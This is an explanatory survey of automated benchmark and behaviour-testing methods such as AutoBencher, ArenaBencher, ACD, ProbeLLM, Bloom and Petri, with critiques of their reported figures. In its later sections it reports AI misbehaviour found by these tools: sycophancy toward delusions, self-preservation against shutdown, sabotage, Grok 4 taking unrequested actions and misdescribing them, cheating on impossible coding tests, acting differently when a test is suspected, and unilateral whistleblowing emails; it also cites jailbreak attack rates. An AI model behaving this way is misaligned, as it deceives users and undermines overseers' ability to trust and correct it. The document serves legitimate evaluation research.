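In history, Li and colleagues compared AutoBencher's tests with four MMLU history subjects. On their averages and with their weights, the human-made tests score

0.05 + 1 × 0.103 + 10 × 0.031 = 0.46

and AutoBencher's score

0.39 + 1 × 0.440 + 10 × 0.042 = 1.25.

Novelty and difficulty each account for 0.34 of the increase, and separability accounts for 0.11. The table shows the same calculation for all five capability domains. The first three use MMLU subjects for comparison, and the other two use a multilingual question-answering benchmark and a set of basic mathematics problems. Each cell lists novelty, difficulty and separability in that order.

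| Domain | Human-made tests | *J* | AutoBencher | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05, 0.103, 0.031 | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.440, 0.042 | 1.25 |
| Economics | 0.13, 0.056, 0.011 | 0.30 | 0.43, 0.321, 0.026 | 1.01 |
| Science | 0.22, 0.400, 0.020 | 0.82 | 0.39, 0.475, 0.031 | 1.18 |
| Multilingual | 0.24, 0.606, 0.043 | 1.28 | 0.57, 0.113, 0.047 | 1.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.24, 0.386, 0.178 | 2.41 | 0.84, 0.514, 0.122 | 2.57 |

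Li and colleagues' own table contradicts their claim that the improvements hold in all domains. The multilingual test is far easier than the human-made one and has a lower *J*, and the mathematics test separates models less well. The earlier version of the paper (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) has the same figures, so they were not introduced in the final edit. Perhaps someone swapped the two multilingual difficulty scores by mistake. If so, the claim about difficulty would hold, but the one about separability in mathematics would still be wrong.

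The paper's headline gains are 27% in novelty, 22% in difficulty and 1% in separability. These are percentage-point differences, and they match the averages for history, economics and science alone. Across all five domains, the average gain is 35 points in novelty and 6 points in difficulty, while separability falls slightly.

The separability result is doubtful even in the three knowledge domains. Li and colleagues also list the accuracy of each of the 17 models. Applying their formula to that list gives 0.153 for the MMLU history subjects and 0.062 for AutoBencher's history test, which reverses the order in the table. The order also reverses in economics and science. With these values, MMLU history would have a *J* of 1.68 and AutoBencher's test 1.45. One possible explanation is that the main table covers fewer models. Among the six models with the best average ranks in history, AutoBencher's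 test spreads accuracies more widely than MMLU. The user's choice of models can therefore determine which test scores higher.

#### Topics or questions

AutoBencher's tests could be hard because of their topics or because of how GPT-4 wrote the questions. Its questions need a written answer, which alone makes them harder than MMLU's four-option questions. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues gave the discovered topics to crowd workers, who wrote their own challenging questions using Wikipedia.

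Averaged over the three knowledge domains, novelty was 0.13 for MMLU, 0.30 for the crowd workers' tests and 0.40 for AutoBencher's. Difficulty, in the same order, was 0.19, 0.22 and 0.41. The topics alone therefore account for more than half of the gain in novelty but only about a sixth of the gain in difficulty. The crowd workers may have written easier questions than GPT-4 did, but that would still mean much of the difficulty came from the questions rather than the topics.

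The study also bears on the paper's best-known finding, that Google's Gemini Pro had unexpected gaps in its knowledge. On AutoBencher's tests, the model dropped from around sixth or seventh place to 16th in history, 15th in economics and 14th in science, where the topics included secret societies, Fordism (Henry Ford's system of mass production) and the Permian extinction. Only the economics gap clearly remained on the crowd workers' questions, where Gemini Pro again came 15th in economics but eighth in history and fifth in science.

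#### Errors, cost and safety tests

Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the reference answers, with rates of about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. Crowd workers compared the answers to knowledge questions with the Wikipedia text, and doctoral students checked the mathematics. Li and colleagues note that human-made datasets have error rates of 1% to 5%. Even so, a few wrong answer keys matter more in a search for tests on which models score poorly, because a wrong key can make a question look difficult.

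A run used 750,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and cost about $15. Writing the questions took about three quarters of the tokens, and proposing topics took only 43,000. The $15 excludes running the full pool of models, which Li and colleagues put at another $30 for choosing the topic and $15 for the final evaluation, plus about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The total of about $60 is still much less than the thousands of dollars they say expert-written datasets often cost.

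In the safety setting, AutoBencher's requests had an attack success rate of 38%, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two human-made benchmarks. An automated attack that adds meaningless text to each HarmBench request reached 45%, but it tunes every request separately, whereas AutoBencher searches for categories of request that models fail to refuse.

Crowd workers rated 98.4% of the safety requests as harmful, but the threshold was low: an average score just above 1 on a five-point scale was enough. One published example asks for a workplace workshop in which a team sacrifices a colleague's project for the good of the company. GPT-3.5 complied, and the paper presents the model's answer as unsafe. Many managers would disagree, and the attack success rate depends on whether such answers count as unsafe.

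### Page views as a stand-in for importance

Before AutoBencher's search begins, people choose the domain, the properties and their weights, the pool of models, and the benchmarks that count as existing knowledge. Most of these choices affect how informative a test is about models. Difficulty, separability and novelty are all calculated from models' accuracies, and only salience expresses a judgement that the topic is worth testing.

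For mathematics and safety, Li and colleagues made that judgement by hand and removed descriptions they considered unimportant or harmless. For history, economics, science and the multilingual tests, they counted a topic as salient if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. This method takes little effort, is reproducible and excludes obscure topics, but page views measure interest, which is only loosely related to importance. The history tests included "list of inventors killed by their own invention", which must have passed the filter. Many people enjoy such a list, but few would make knowledge of it a goal for AI development. An article on a water-treatment standard might have few readers even though errors about it could make people ill.

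Salience acts only as a threshold and does not enter *J*, so a topic with 50 million views has no advantage over one with 500,000. Models usually know less about less popular topics, so a search for difficulty will tend to favour topics just above the threshold. The paper lists Fordism, the topic behind the economics finding, at 0.5 million views, right at the threshold. A cut-off of one million would have excluded it.

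Popular topics can also produce obscure questions. The article on the Permian extinction had 1.6 million views, but one question drawn from it asks how far below normal the ratio of two carbon isotopes is in buried organic matter. The answer may matter to a geologist, but most of the article's readers probably wanted to know which species died out.

Li and colleagues tested salience in one domain by asking crowd workers to rate economics questions from AutoBencher and MMLU on a five-point scale, from "no importance" (scored 0) to "critical importance". AutoBencher's questions had a slightly higher average, 2.11 against 1.87. Their ratings were also more uneven, with 41% rated of high or critical importance (29% for MMLU) and 10% rated of no importance (2% for MMLU). Li and colleagues write that a majority of AutoBencher's questions were rated highly important, but 41% is not a majority. The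 ratings suggest that the page-view filter did no worse on average than the makers of MMLU, at least in economics and as judged by crowd workers. A central bank or an economics teacher might judge the questions differently.

In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) removed the salience condition and made difficulty the only objective. Their program searches about 3,200 topics for texts that are hard to translate. A model generated the topics by repeatedly subdividing science, business, law, education and culture. The program sometimes tries a new topic, and otherwise returns to the one that has produced the worst translations so far. It spent $104 to find ten topics with an average difficulty of 19.7 on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated by simulation that random sampling would reach only 18.2 for $10,403.

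The five hardest topics were all legal, including leasehold estates and the difference between prison and jail. This finding would be very useful to a court that hires translators but might not matter to a company that makes a travel app.

### BeTaL: tuning a human-made template

AutoBencher makes tests as difficult as it can. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) instead aim for a chosen difficulty in *Automating Benchmark Design*. Their method, BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop), starts from a human-made template with settings that a model can adjust and a program that generates items and correct answers.

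In one template, particles move around a square board, and the test-taker has to say where they end up. The settings include the size of the board, from 5 to 100 squares a side, the number of moves, and whether the board rotates. Another template gives a starting number and a final number and asks for the operations that connect them. For example, a test-taker could get from 3 to 72 by doubling, squaring and doubling again. The third extends τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and varies settings such as the number of airline passengers and bags.

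The user sets a target accuracy *ρ* for a particular test-taker, and the designer, a strong reasoning model, works towards it.

1. The designer chooses values for the settings.
2. The program generates a small set of items with answers.
3. The test-taker attempts them and reaches an accuracy *ρ̂*.
4. The designer receives a summary of its choices and their results, and tries again.
5. After ten rounds, the method returns the settings with the smallest gap, |*ρ̂* − *ρ*|.

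If the target is 50% and a test-taker scores 80% on the first set, the score is 30 points above the target, and the designer might make the next set harder with a bigger board and more moves. In the experiments, designers learned to switch off board movements to make items easier, since moving the board also moves every particle on it. An unsolvable test no longer counts as a success under this objective unless the target is zero. The generating program also supplies the answers, so a model's mistaken answer key cannot make a test look difficult.

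Dsouza and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 as designers and OpenAI's o4-mini as the test-taker, with targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. On newly generated items, the average gap from the target ranged from 5.0 to 13.2 points across the designers and templates. They describe the improvement over other methods as two- to fourfold. Against their strongest general baseline, a random search that saves good settings and varies them, the improvement was between 1.1-fold and 2.8-fold, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The designers probably help, but with only three repetitions of each experiment, it is hard to say by how much.

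Part of the problem is that each τ-bench setting got only 30 items during the search, which leaves a standard error of 9 points when true accuracy is 50%. With GPT-5 as designer, the average gap on τ-bench was 5.3 points during the search and 13.2 on new items, partly because the smallest of ten noisy gaps is likely to understate the true gap.

BeTaL's objective has no term for importance. People decide what is important when they choose the template, because every setting produces another version of the same task. If τ-bench is a good test of customer service, a harder version may be too, but changing the difficulty of a task about following particles around a board won't make it useful if it wasn't already. Choosing the template gives people firmer control than a page-view threshold does, but it prevents BeTaL from discovering new topics. BeTaL also needs tasks with adjustable settings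 and checkable answers, which Dsouza and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for every ability. A test of tactful medical advice, for example, would be hard to put in this form.

Dsouza and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the settings for τ-bench, then programmed the feasible ones themselves. The model added some that the human designers had left out, such as how cooperative the customer is and whether the customer states preferences openly. With these settings, gaps were as low as 1.1 points for medium tests and 1.7 for hard ones. For the easier targets, they reached 24.4 points with GPT-5 as designer and 23.3 with Opus, compared with 15.6 and 13.3 for the human-made settings. An uncooperative customer seems realistic to test, so the model's ideas may have been valuable even where they made difficulty harder to control, but the experiment had no way to measure this.

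### ArenaBencher: rewriting existing items

Existing benchmarks have topics that people chose, but their items leak into training data. *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the benchmark and replaces its items one at a time. GPT-4o describes the ability each original item tests, such as multi-step arithmetic with distances. It then writes five new versions meant to test the same ability, and checks that each has a correct answer and matches the description.

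Three models from a pool of six attempt the versions that pass. The program keeps the three versions on which these models do worst on average and shows them to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. After three rounds, the version with the highest average loss replaces the original. Liu and colleagues use several models because an item written to be hard for one model may be easy for others.

They applied the method to GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (which tests everyday reasoning), and a set of harmful requests. The table gives difficulty and separability in percentage points, calculated with AutoBencher's formulas. For the harmful requests, difficulty is the attack success rate against the most resistant model.

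| Benchmark | Difficulty before | Difficulty after | Separability before | Separability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 41.4 | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 31.4 | 47.0 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Harmful requests | 5.2 | 24.2 | 17.1 | 14.5 |

All three benchmarks became harder. On GSM8K, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%. But separability also fell on all three, although Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that it improves. The drop in separability is a natural result of choosing items that several models fail together, since such items lower every model's score.

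Another of their measures, fairness, necessarily conflicts with separability. They define fairness as 100% minus the average deviation in the models' failure rates. A model's failure rate is 100% minus its accuracy, so that deviation is the separability. Fairness and separability therefore always add up to 100%, as they do in the published results, apart from rounding, and no rewritten benchmark could improve both. Both properties sound desirable, and the conflict appears only in the formulas, which is a good reason for people to read an objective's formulas as well as the names of its terms.

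Three experts checked 100 of the new GSM8K items and judged that 96 were correct and solvable and that 95 still tested the original ability. With a sample of this size, the true share of faulty items could be as high as about 10%, much too low to explain a drop of more than 30 points in the best model's accuracy. Most of the added difficulty on GSM8K is therefore real, at least for this pool of models, the largest of which has seven billion parameters. GPT-4o writes and checks the items without any privileged information, so the method may struggle to produce reliable items for models stronger than GPT-4o.

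Liu and colleagues also describe a failure in which the original item was a fantasy story about distances that required multiplication and subtraction. GPT-4o correctly described the ability being tested, but its new version added a division step and left out a time limit needed to answer the question. The new version still passed GPT-4o's check.

A more basic weakness is that GPT-4o writes each new item to fit its own description of the ability being tested. The makers of GSM8K wanted to test multi-step reasoning in general, but they did not write down what each problem was for. If GPT-4o's description is too narrow or mistaken, a new item can match it and still move away from what the makers wanted. Small shifts could build up if someone ran the method on its own output year after year. People could limit this by approving the descriptions for a sample of items before GPT-4o writes new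 ones, which would take much less time than writing the items.

### Agents that build whole benchmarks

By 2026, researchers had given agents most of the work of building benchmarks. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), a researcher describes a software-engineering benchmark in ordinary language, and agents collect the items and check that they run. The planner in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) also writes the specification, based on the user's requirements.

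These systems let researchers study how much direction an agent needs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin, Weston and colleagues at Meta (2026) had an agent build benchmarks of ten research tasks each. The agent revised each benchmark over ten rounds, using two models' scores and model judges' verdicts on whether the tasks were valid, feasible and useful. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the process, on the best version.

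When the agent chose everything itself, Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the resulting benchmark, so it was saturated from the start. When a human gave the agent a one-sentence instruction to test whether a model can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism, Opus 5 scored 83.1. When the human gave the agent a detailed specification and a list of sources, Opus 5 scored 65.9. The difference was smaller for a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, where the score fell from 90.7 with one sentence of instruction to 84.4 with a detailed specification and sources.

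The evidence is limited. Only one run lacked direction, and it produced a benchmark on a different subject. The agent also received the detailed instructions and the sources together, so the experiment cannot show which helped. The sources may have worked much as privileged information does in AutoBencher, by giving the agent material for questions it could not have written unaided. If so, some of the apparent need for human judgement is a need for good documents, which agents may soon find for themselves.

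*Aligning Autoresearch* distinguishes this kind of help from choosing which problems deserve a hard test, which it calls "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate". Its scores cannot confirm that view, because they measure the benchmarks' difficulty, and only a model judged their usefulness.

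## Finding unknown weaknesses and measuring how common they are

AutoBencher, BeTaL and ArenaBencher all start from something people already want to measure, such as knowledge of history or skill at customer service. A developer with a new model also needs to find failures that nobody has thought to test for, and then work out whether each one is a fluke or something users will run into every day.

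Researchers often find weaknesses and measure how common they are in two separate steps. A model first searches widely for anything that goes wrong, and a person reads what it found. Suppose the search turns up a conversation in which a chatbot encourages a user who believes she can talk to her cat by telepathy. The person writes a short description of that behaviour, and a model uses it to build a suite of test conversations and count how many produce the behaviour. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) recommend this order for two Anthropic tools, with Petri used to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

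A search for failures can't by itself measure how common they are. Because it targets failures, the share of its attempts that find one depends largely on how effective the search is. If it also discards repeats, it counts each failure once, whether that failure affects one conversation in ten or one in a million.

### Searching without a declared target

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes ACD, a search method that is given almost no direction. One model, called the scientist, proposes tasks, and a second, which can be another copy of the same model, attempts them. ACD keeps an archive of tasks, which at first holds only trivial ones such as returning a greeting.

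1. The scientist reads a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a Python program. The program contains several versions of the task, instructions for the test-taker and a scoring method. Tasks with one right answer get an exact check, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
2. The scientist looks for errors in its draft, sees how easily the test-taker solves it and adjusts the difficulty.
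3. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the closest tasks in the archive. The scientist compares the draft with them and discards it unless it considers the draft "interestingly new".
4. The test-taker attempts the task several times. ACD records a capability if it consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

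In the main experiment, GPT-4o filled both roles for 5,000 rounds. The novelty filter passed 1,330 tasks, which fell into 25 clusters ranging from Sudoku to legal interpretation. The cost was about 10 cents per task. Around a fifth of new proposals were still passing the filter at the end.

Few people would have written tests for some of the failures. In one task, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did everything except replace "dog", yet it solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues. Lu and colleagues also ran the search on Llama 3-8B, a smaller model, and found a logic puzzle that made it loop until it ran out of tokens. GPT-4o's training data ended before Llama 3-8B was released, so the scientist could not have been recalling weaknesses already reported.

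To check the results, Lu and colleagues asked people recruited online to read the tasks and GPT-4o's answers. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers matched the automatic scores with an F1 of 0.86. Agreement was lower on tasks they rated very difficult. The automatic scoring accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones.

One answer that the paper presents as surprisingly good spatial reasoning looks wrong. The task describes a solid from the front, the side and above, and asks what it is. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid 3 units tall from base to apex, with a total height of 5 units, which is impossible. The answer also leaves out the rectangular part below the triangle in the side view. The task may be faulty too, since on a natural reading the front view is 7 units tall and the side view is 5.

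The choice of scientist greatly affects the results. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and GPT-4o still the test-taker, 2,873 tasks passed the filter and fell into 46 clusters. Many of the tasks were stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues conclude that using several scientists would cover more ground. But the scientist also decides which tasks count as new, so Claude may have produced more ideas or may just have applied a looser standard, and neither total is an estimate of how many abilities GPT-4o has.

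Before ACD starts, people do little beyond choosing the models and writing instructions for the scientist model. Most of the human work comes afterwards. ACD can write a report on its own findings, but Lu and colleagues still found manual review useful for picking out the most surprising examples, and they advise using ACD alongside existing tests. Because no one sets a target, a model's judgment of what is interesting guides the search, and someone still has to decide whether the weaknesses it finds matter.

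### Grouping failures into patterns

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by how the model goes wrong, because a list of hundreds of separate failures is hard to act on. Its search starts with questions from existing benchmarks, such as MMLU, and alternates between two ways of generating new ones. A broad step generates a question on a topic unlike those already covered, and a local step slightly changes an earlier question to test whether the failure recurs.

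The program gives each earlier question a priority, which helps it choose where to search next:

priority = *E*/*N* + *β*√(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of times the program has built on the question, *E* is how many of the resulting questions the test-taker failed, *N*ₚ is the number of visits to the question's parent in the search tree, and *β* sets how much weight the program gives to less-explored questions. Suppose *β* is 1 and the parent has 12 visits. A question that led to 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. A question that led to 1 failure in 2 tries scores 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the program returns to it even though its failure rate is lower.

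After the search, GPT-5.2 describes each error, and the program clusters the failures by both question and error description, because clustering by question alone would mostly sort them by topic. For larger clusters, a model reads typical and borderline failures, each next to a similar question that the test-taker got right, and writes a description of the pattern. The correct answers help it avoid overstating how far the weakness extends.

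With 500 questions per model, ProbeLLM found 19 failure patterns for Llama 3.1 8B and 10 for DeepSeek-V3.2, while errors on the existing benchmarks formed only four clusters for each model. However, between 32% and 51% of failures fitted no cluster in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure.

ProbeLLM's results show why an error rate found by searching for failures doesn't measure how common those failures are. GPT-5.2 got 32% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama is the weaker model and probably didn't just write harder questions, so some of the difference may come from wrong reference answers. Five people checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions and judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. Even a 6% fault rate could explain a fair share of a strong model's apparent failures.

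The method needs seed questions from a person and answers that a program or a web search can verify, so it could not look for flattery. A person also has to decide what to do with the patterns it finds. One cluster of GPT-5.2's errors concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a laboratory technique called electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy. Some chemists would want this weakness fixed, but most users would never notice it.

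### Finding what a benchmark leaves out

Benchmarks can also miss failures because no item covers the subject. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such omissions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another model labels each feature in words, such as "palindrome checking algorithms", and the researchers treat each feature as a concept.

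They run every benchmark item through the model and record how strongly each concept activates, averaged over the tokens in the item. A concept's coverage is its total activation on the benchmark divided by that of the average concept, so 1 is average and a value near 0 means the benchmark hardly touches it. The model's score on a concept is

Σ*mᵢsᵢ* / Σ*sᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the concept's activation on item *i* and *mᵢ* is the model's mark on that item, from 0 to 1. If a concept activates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three items and the model gets only the first one right, its score on that concept is 0.6.

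For Llama 3.1 8B, Bohacek and colleagues found 314 concepts missing entirely from a suite of ten benchmarks. Many concerned the assistant's own conduct, such as explaining why it needs more information, while English football was among the best-covered subjects. In a separate analysis, computer security and compilation (turning source code into a runnable program) were among the least-covered concepts in SWE-bench. This is plausible because none of the twelve projects behind SWE-bench is a compiler or a security tool.

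Most omissions are harmless. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to mention football. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the missing ones that seemed relevant. It flagged, for example, that a test of social reasoning had nothing on instructions about how someone should behave. A person who knows the target has to decide whether that is a gap. The researchers provide a web tool for inspecting the underlying items.

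The method cannot find a concept that the model does not represent, and the model may be weakest on those concepts. A low score can also mean that a concept tends to appear in hard questions. Polite refusal was one of the lowest-scoring concepts for Llama, but the suite mainly tests facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well Llama turns down a request. To measure that, someone would have to give Llama requests it ought to refuse and count how often it refuses.

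### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Bloom automates that kind of count. A person writes a seed file that describes the behaviour, sets options such as conversation length and the models that will run the test, and can include example transcripts. The description of what Gupta and colleagues call delusional sycophancy covers an AI that validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. Bloom then takes four steps.

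1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it might arise and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the user, the test-taker's standing instructions and how the behaviour might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and makes up the output of any tools, while the test-taker responds. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
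4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour. Another model reads the results and writes a report on the whole suite.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three suites of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role except test-taker. The researchers say designing and generating the tests took only a few days.

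The four behaviours were delusional sycophancy, self-preferential bias (favouring its own work when it should be neutral), self-preservation (such as resisting shutdown), and sabotage. The sabotage tests explicitly instructed the model to pursue a hidden harmful goal, so a high score shows that a model is able and willing to follow such instructions, not that it would sabotage anything on its own initiative.

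Chance affects these results less than those of the small searches in the previous section. If the true rate is 20%, the rate measured on a suite of 100 independent conversations has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and pooling three such suites reduces it to about 2.3.

A more serious problem is that Bloom writes scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so an elicitation rate of 20% does not mean that a fifth of real conversations show it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly notes that the absolute size of Petri's scores depends on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Comparisons between models on the same seed are more informative. A developer would have to sample real users' conversations to find out how often the behaviour occurs in them.

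### Testing Bloom and its judge

Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom on models they had deliberately altered. They used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten unusual habits, such as flattering users or becoming peppier as a conversation went on. They compared each altered model with the normal one across 50 conversations, without showing the judge the instructions.

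Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so Bloom's result of no difference was arguably correct.

The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers used the same description to tell the altered model how to behave and Bloom what to look for. A habit a model picks up in training might appear in ways nobody thought to describe.

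To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Part of that lead is probably because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

A rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. If a judge gave every transcript two points more than a person would, the correlation would be perfect, but transcripts that people scored at 5 would reach the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high bands, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high bands. This is reassuring for clear cases, but the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each had only three or four. Anyone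 measuring a new behaviour would need to label some transcripts themselves, and might also use a judge from another company, since judges can favour models from their own family.

Judges also differ in consistency. When the researchers had each transcript scored five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5 often did. Consistent scores can still be wrong. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 Petri transcripts by hand and found that a judge that scored one quality at a time matched the human labels better than one that scored them all together.

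### How the target shifts after a person has written it

The person who writes the seed file sets the target, but the models that turn it into a test can change what the test measures. Gupta and colleagues showed this by giving different models the same definition of political bias and having each write 100 political questions. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, and so did Opus 4.1 when it could search the web. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. When the seed file included politically loaded examples, the questions became loaded in both directions.

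A model that stays neutral on neutral questions but goes along with loaded ones would look fair in one of these suites and biased in another, even though all of them would be labeled "political bias".

The results also depend on which model plays the user. In another experiment, the researchers wrote one set of scenarios with Opus 4.1 and had four different models act them out. With most of them, the model altered to become increasingly peppy scored about 6 points higher than the normal one on the ten-point scale. With GPT-5, the gap was about 1 point, so someone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was almost normal. However, the researchers found GPT-5 better at simulating technical settings such as coding.

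Ordinary settings can change the ranking too. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias under various settings and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the order never changes. The rankings were fairly stable when the researchers varied the number of examples (0.66) or the length of the conversation (0.63), but less so when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned (0.38). Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under almost every setting, so that finding looks solid, but the order of the other three does not.

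A person can regain some control by writing more detail into the seed file. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the documentation for a newer version of the tool, includes an example in which the judge must count any preference for the model's own work as bias, whatever the justification. That rule makes scoring simpler, but it also penalises a model for preferring its own work when that work is the best.

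Without such details, much is left to the models. One built-in behaviour, in which an assistant tries to make users emotionally attached to it, is described in just two sentences. From those, a model generates ten scenarios and the standard that the judge will apply. The user can edit these before the test runs, and Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a small sample first to check that it matches what the user had in mind. They call this the most hands-on part of the work. Someone reading the sample would have a good chance of noticing that all the political questions were neutral. The effect of using GPT-5 to play the user would be harder to spot, because the scenarios would look fine.

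### How Petri differs from Bloom

Petri is Anthropic's tool for the search stage. A person writes a seed instruction that describes a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and a judge scores the transcript on many qualities, including deception and cooperation with harmful requests. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach, or write the beginning of the test-taker's reply and let the test-taker continue. These features make failures easier to find, but they would distort a measurement of how common the failures are. Bloom leaves them off by default and lets each conversation run forward once.

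Petri's search also starts closer to human concerns than ACD's, because people write the seed instructions. Anthropic advises writers to draw on real incidents and other safety research, then try their drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily. By January 2026 the library had 181 instructions. Anthropic ran each one with two auditors, and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per test-taker.

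Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users. The researchers read the transcripts to find out why, and found that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the user asked. That description is specific enough to go directly into a Bloom seed file.

Petri has since reached version 3.0, which incorporates Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool is independent of any AI developer. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

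### When the test-taker recognises a test

Both tools depend on made-up situations, which capable models often detect. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user, so a low score may understate its bad behaviour. In the Bloom experiments, Grok 4 and three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) repeatedly wrote that they seemed to be in a test. When Gupta and colleagues removed transcripts with signs of test recognition or other flaws from one suite, the measured rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly.

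Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* distinguishes between two kinds of clue that a model is being tested. Some come from careless simulation, such as contradictory tool outputs or an implausible user, and a better simulation can remove them. Others are part of the scenario itself. For example, a test of whether a model will abuse unusual power has to give it that power, even if this looks suspicious.

Anthropic tried to remove the avoidable clues by rewriting the seed instructions with more concrete detail and adding a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. The median reduction in how often Claude models mentioned being tested was 47.3% with both changes, 21.7% with the new instructions alone, and 37.2% with the classifier alone.

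Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and some models missed them, so the drop doesn't necessarily reflect better behaviour.

Counting how often a model mentions a test also misses cases where it recognizes the test without mentioning it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a different measure, the realism win rate. A judge compares a test transcript with one from real use and picks which one is the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one, so 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

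One experiment used coding tasks that included an impossible software test and instructions not to alter the tests. The auditor's win rate for realism was 4.6% when it had to invent everything, and rose to 32.8% when it had access to real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly. This is some evidence that an artificial setting does not always distort the result, but it comes from one model and one kind of cheating, and even the improved transcripts were usually recognisable as artificial.

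Real materials helped much less when the scenario was dramatic. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues also found that, in comparisons between real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. A model may therefore behave as if it is being tested with some real users too.

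Ahlqvist and colleagues went further in September 2026 by using the test-taker as a critic. The auditor drafts each message or tool output, a copy of the test-taker suggests how to make it more realistic, and the auditor revises it. Several drafts go through this process in parallel, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The table shows the effect across 149 seed instructions, with the change in the judge's overall score for concerning behaviour in the last column.

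| Test-taker | Realism win rate before | Realism win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The transcripts help explain why the models' scores moved in different directions. In the original tests, the auditor often stated the harm openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the more realistic tests, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and the model was more likely to go along with it, often after noticing the problem in its own reasoning. The original scores had made it look safer than it was in these situations. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and had no one to turn to. The more realistic tests rarely included that situation, so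 the behaviour became less common.

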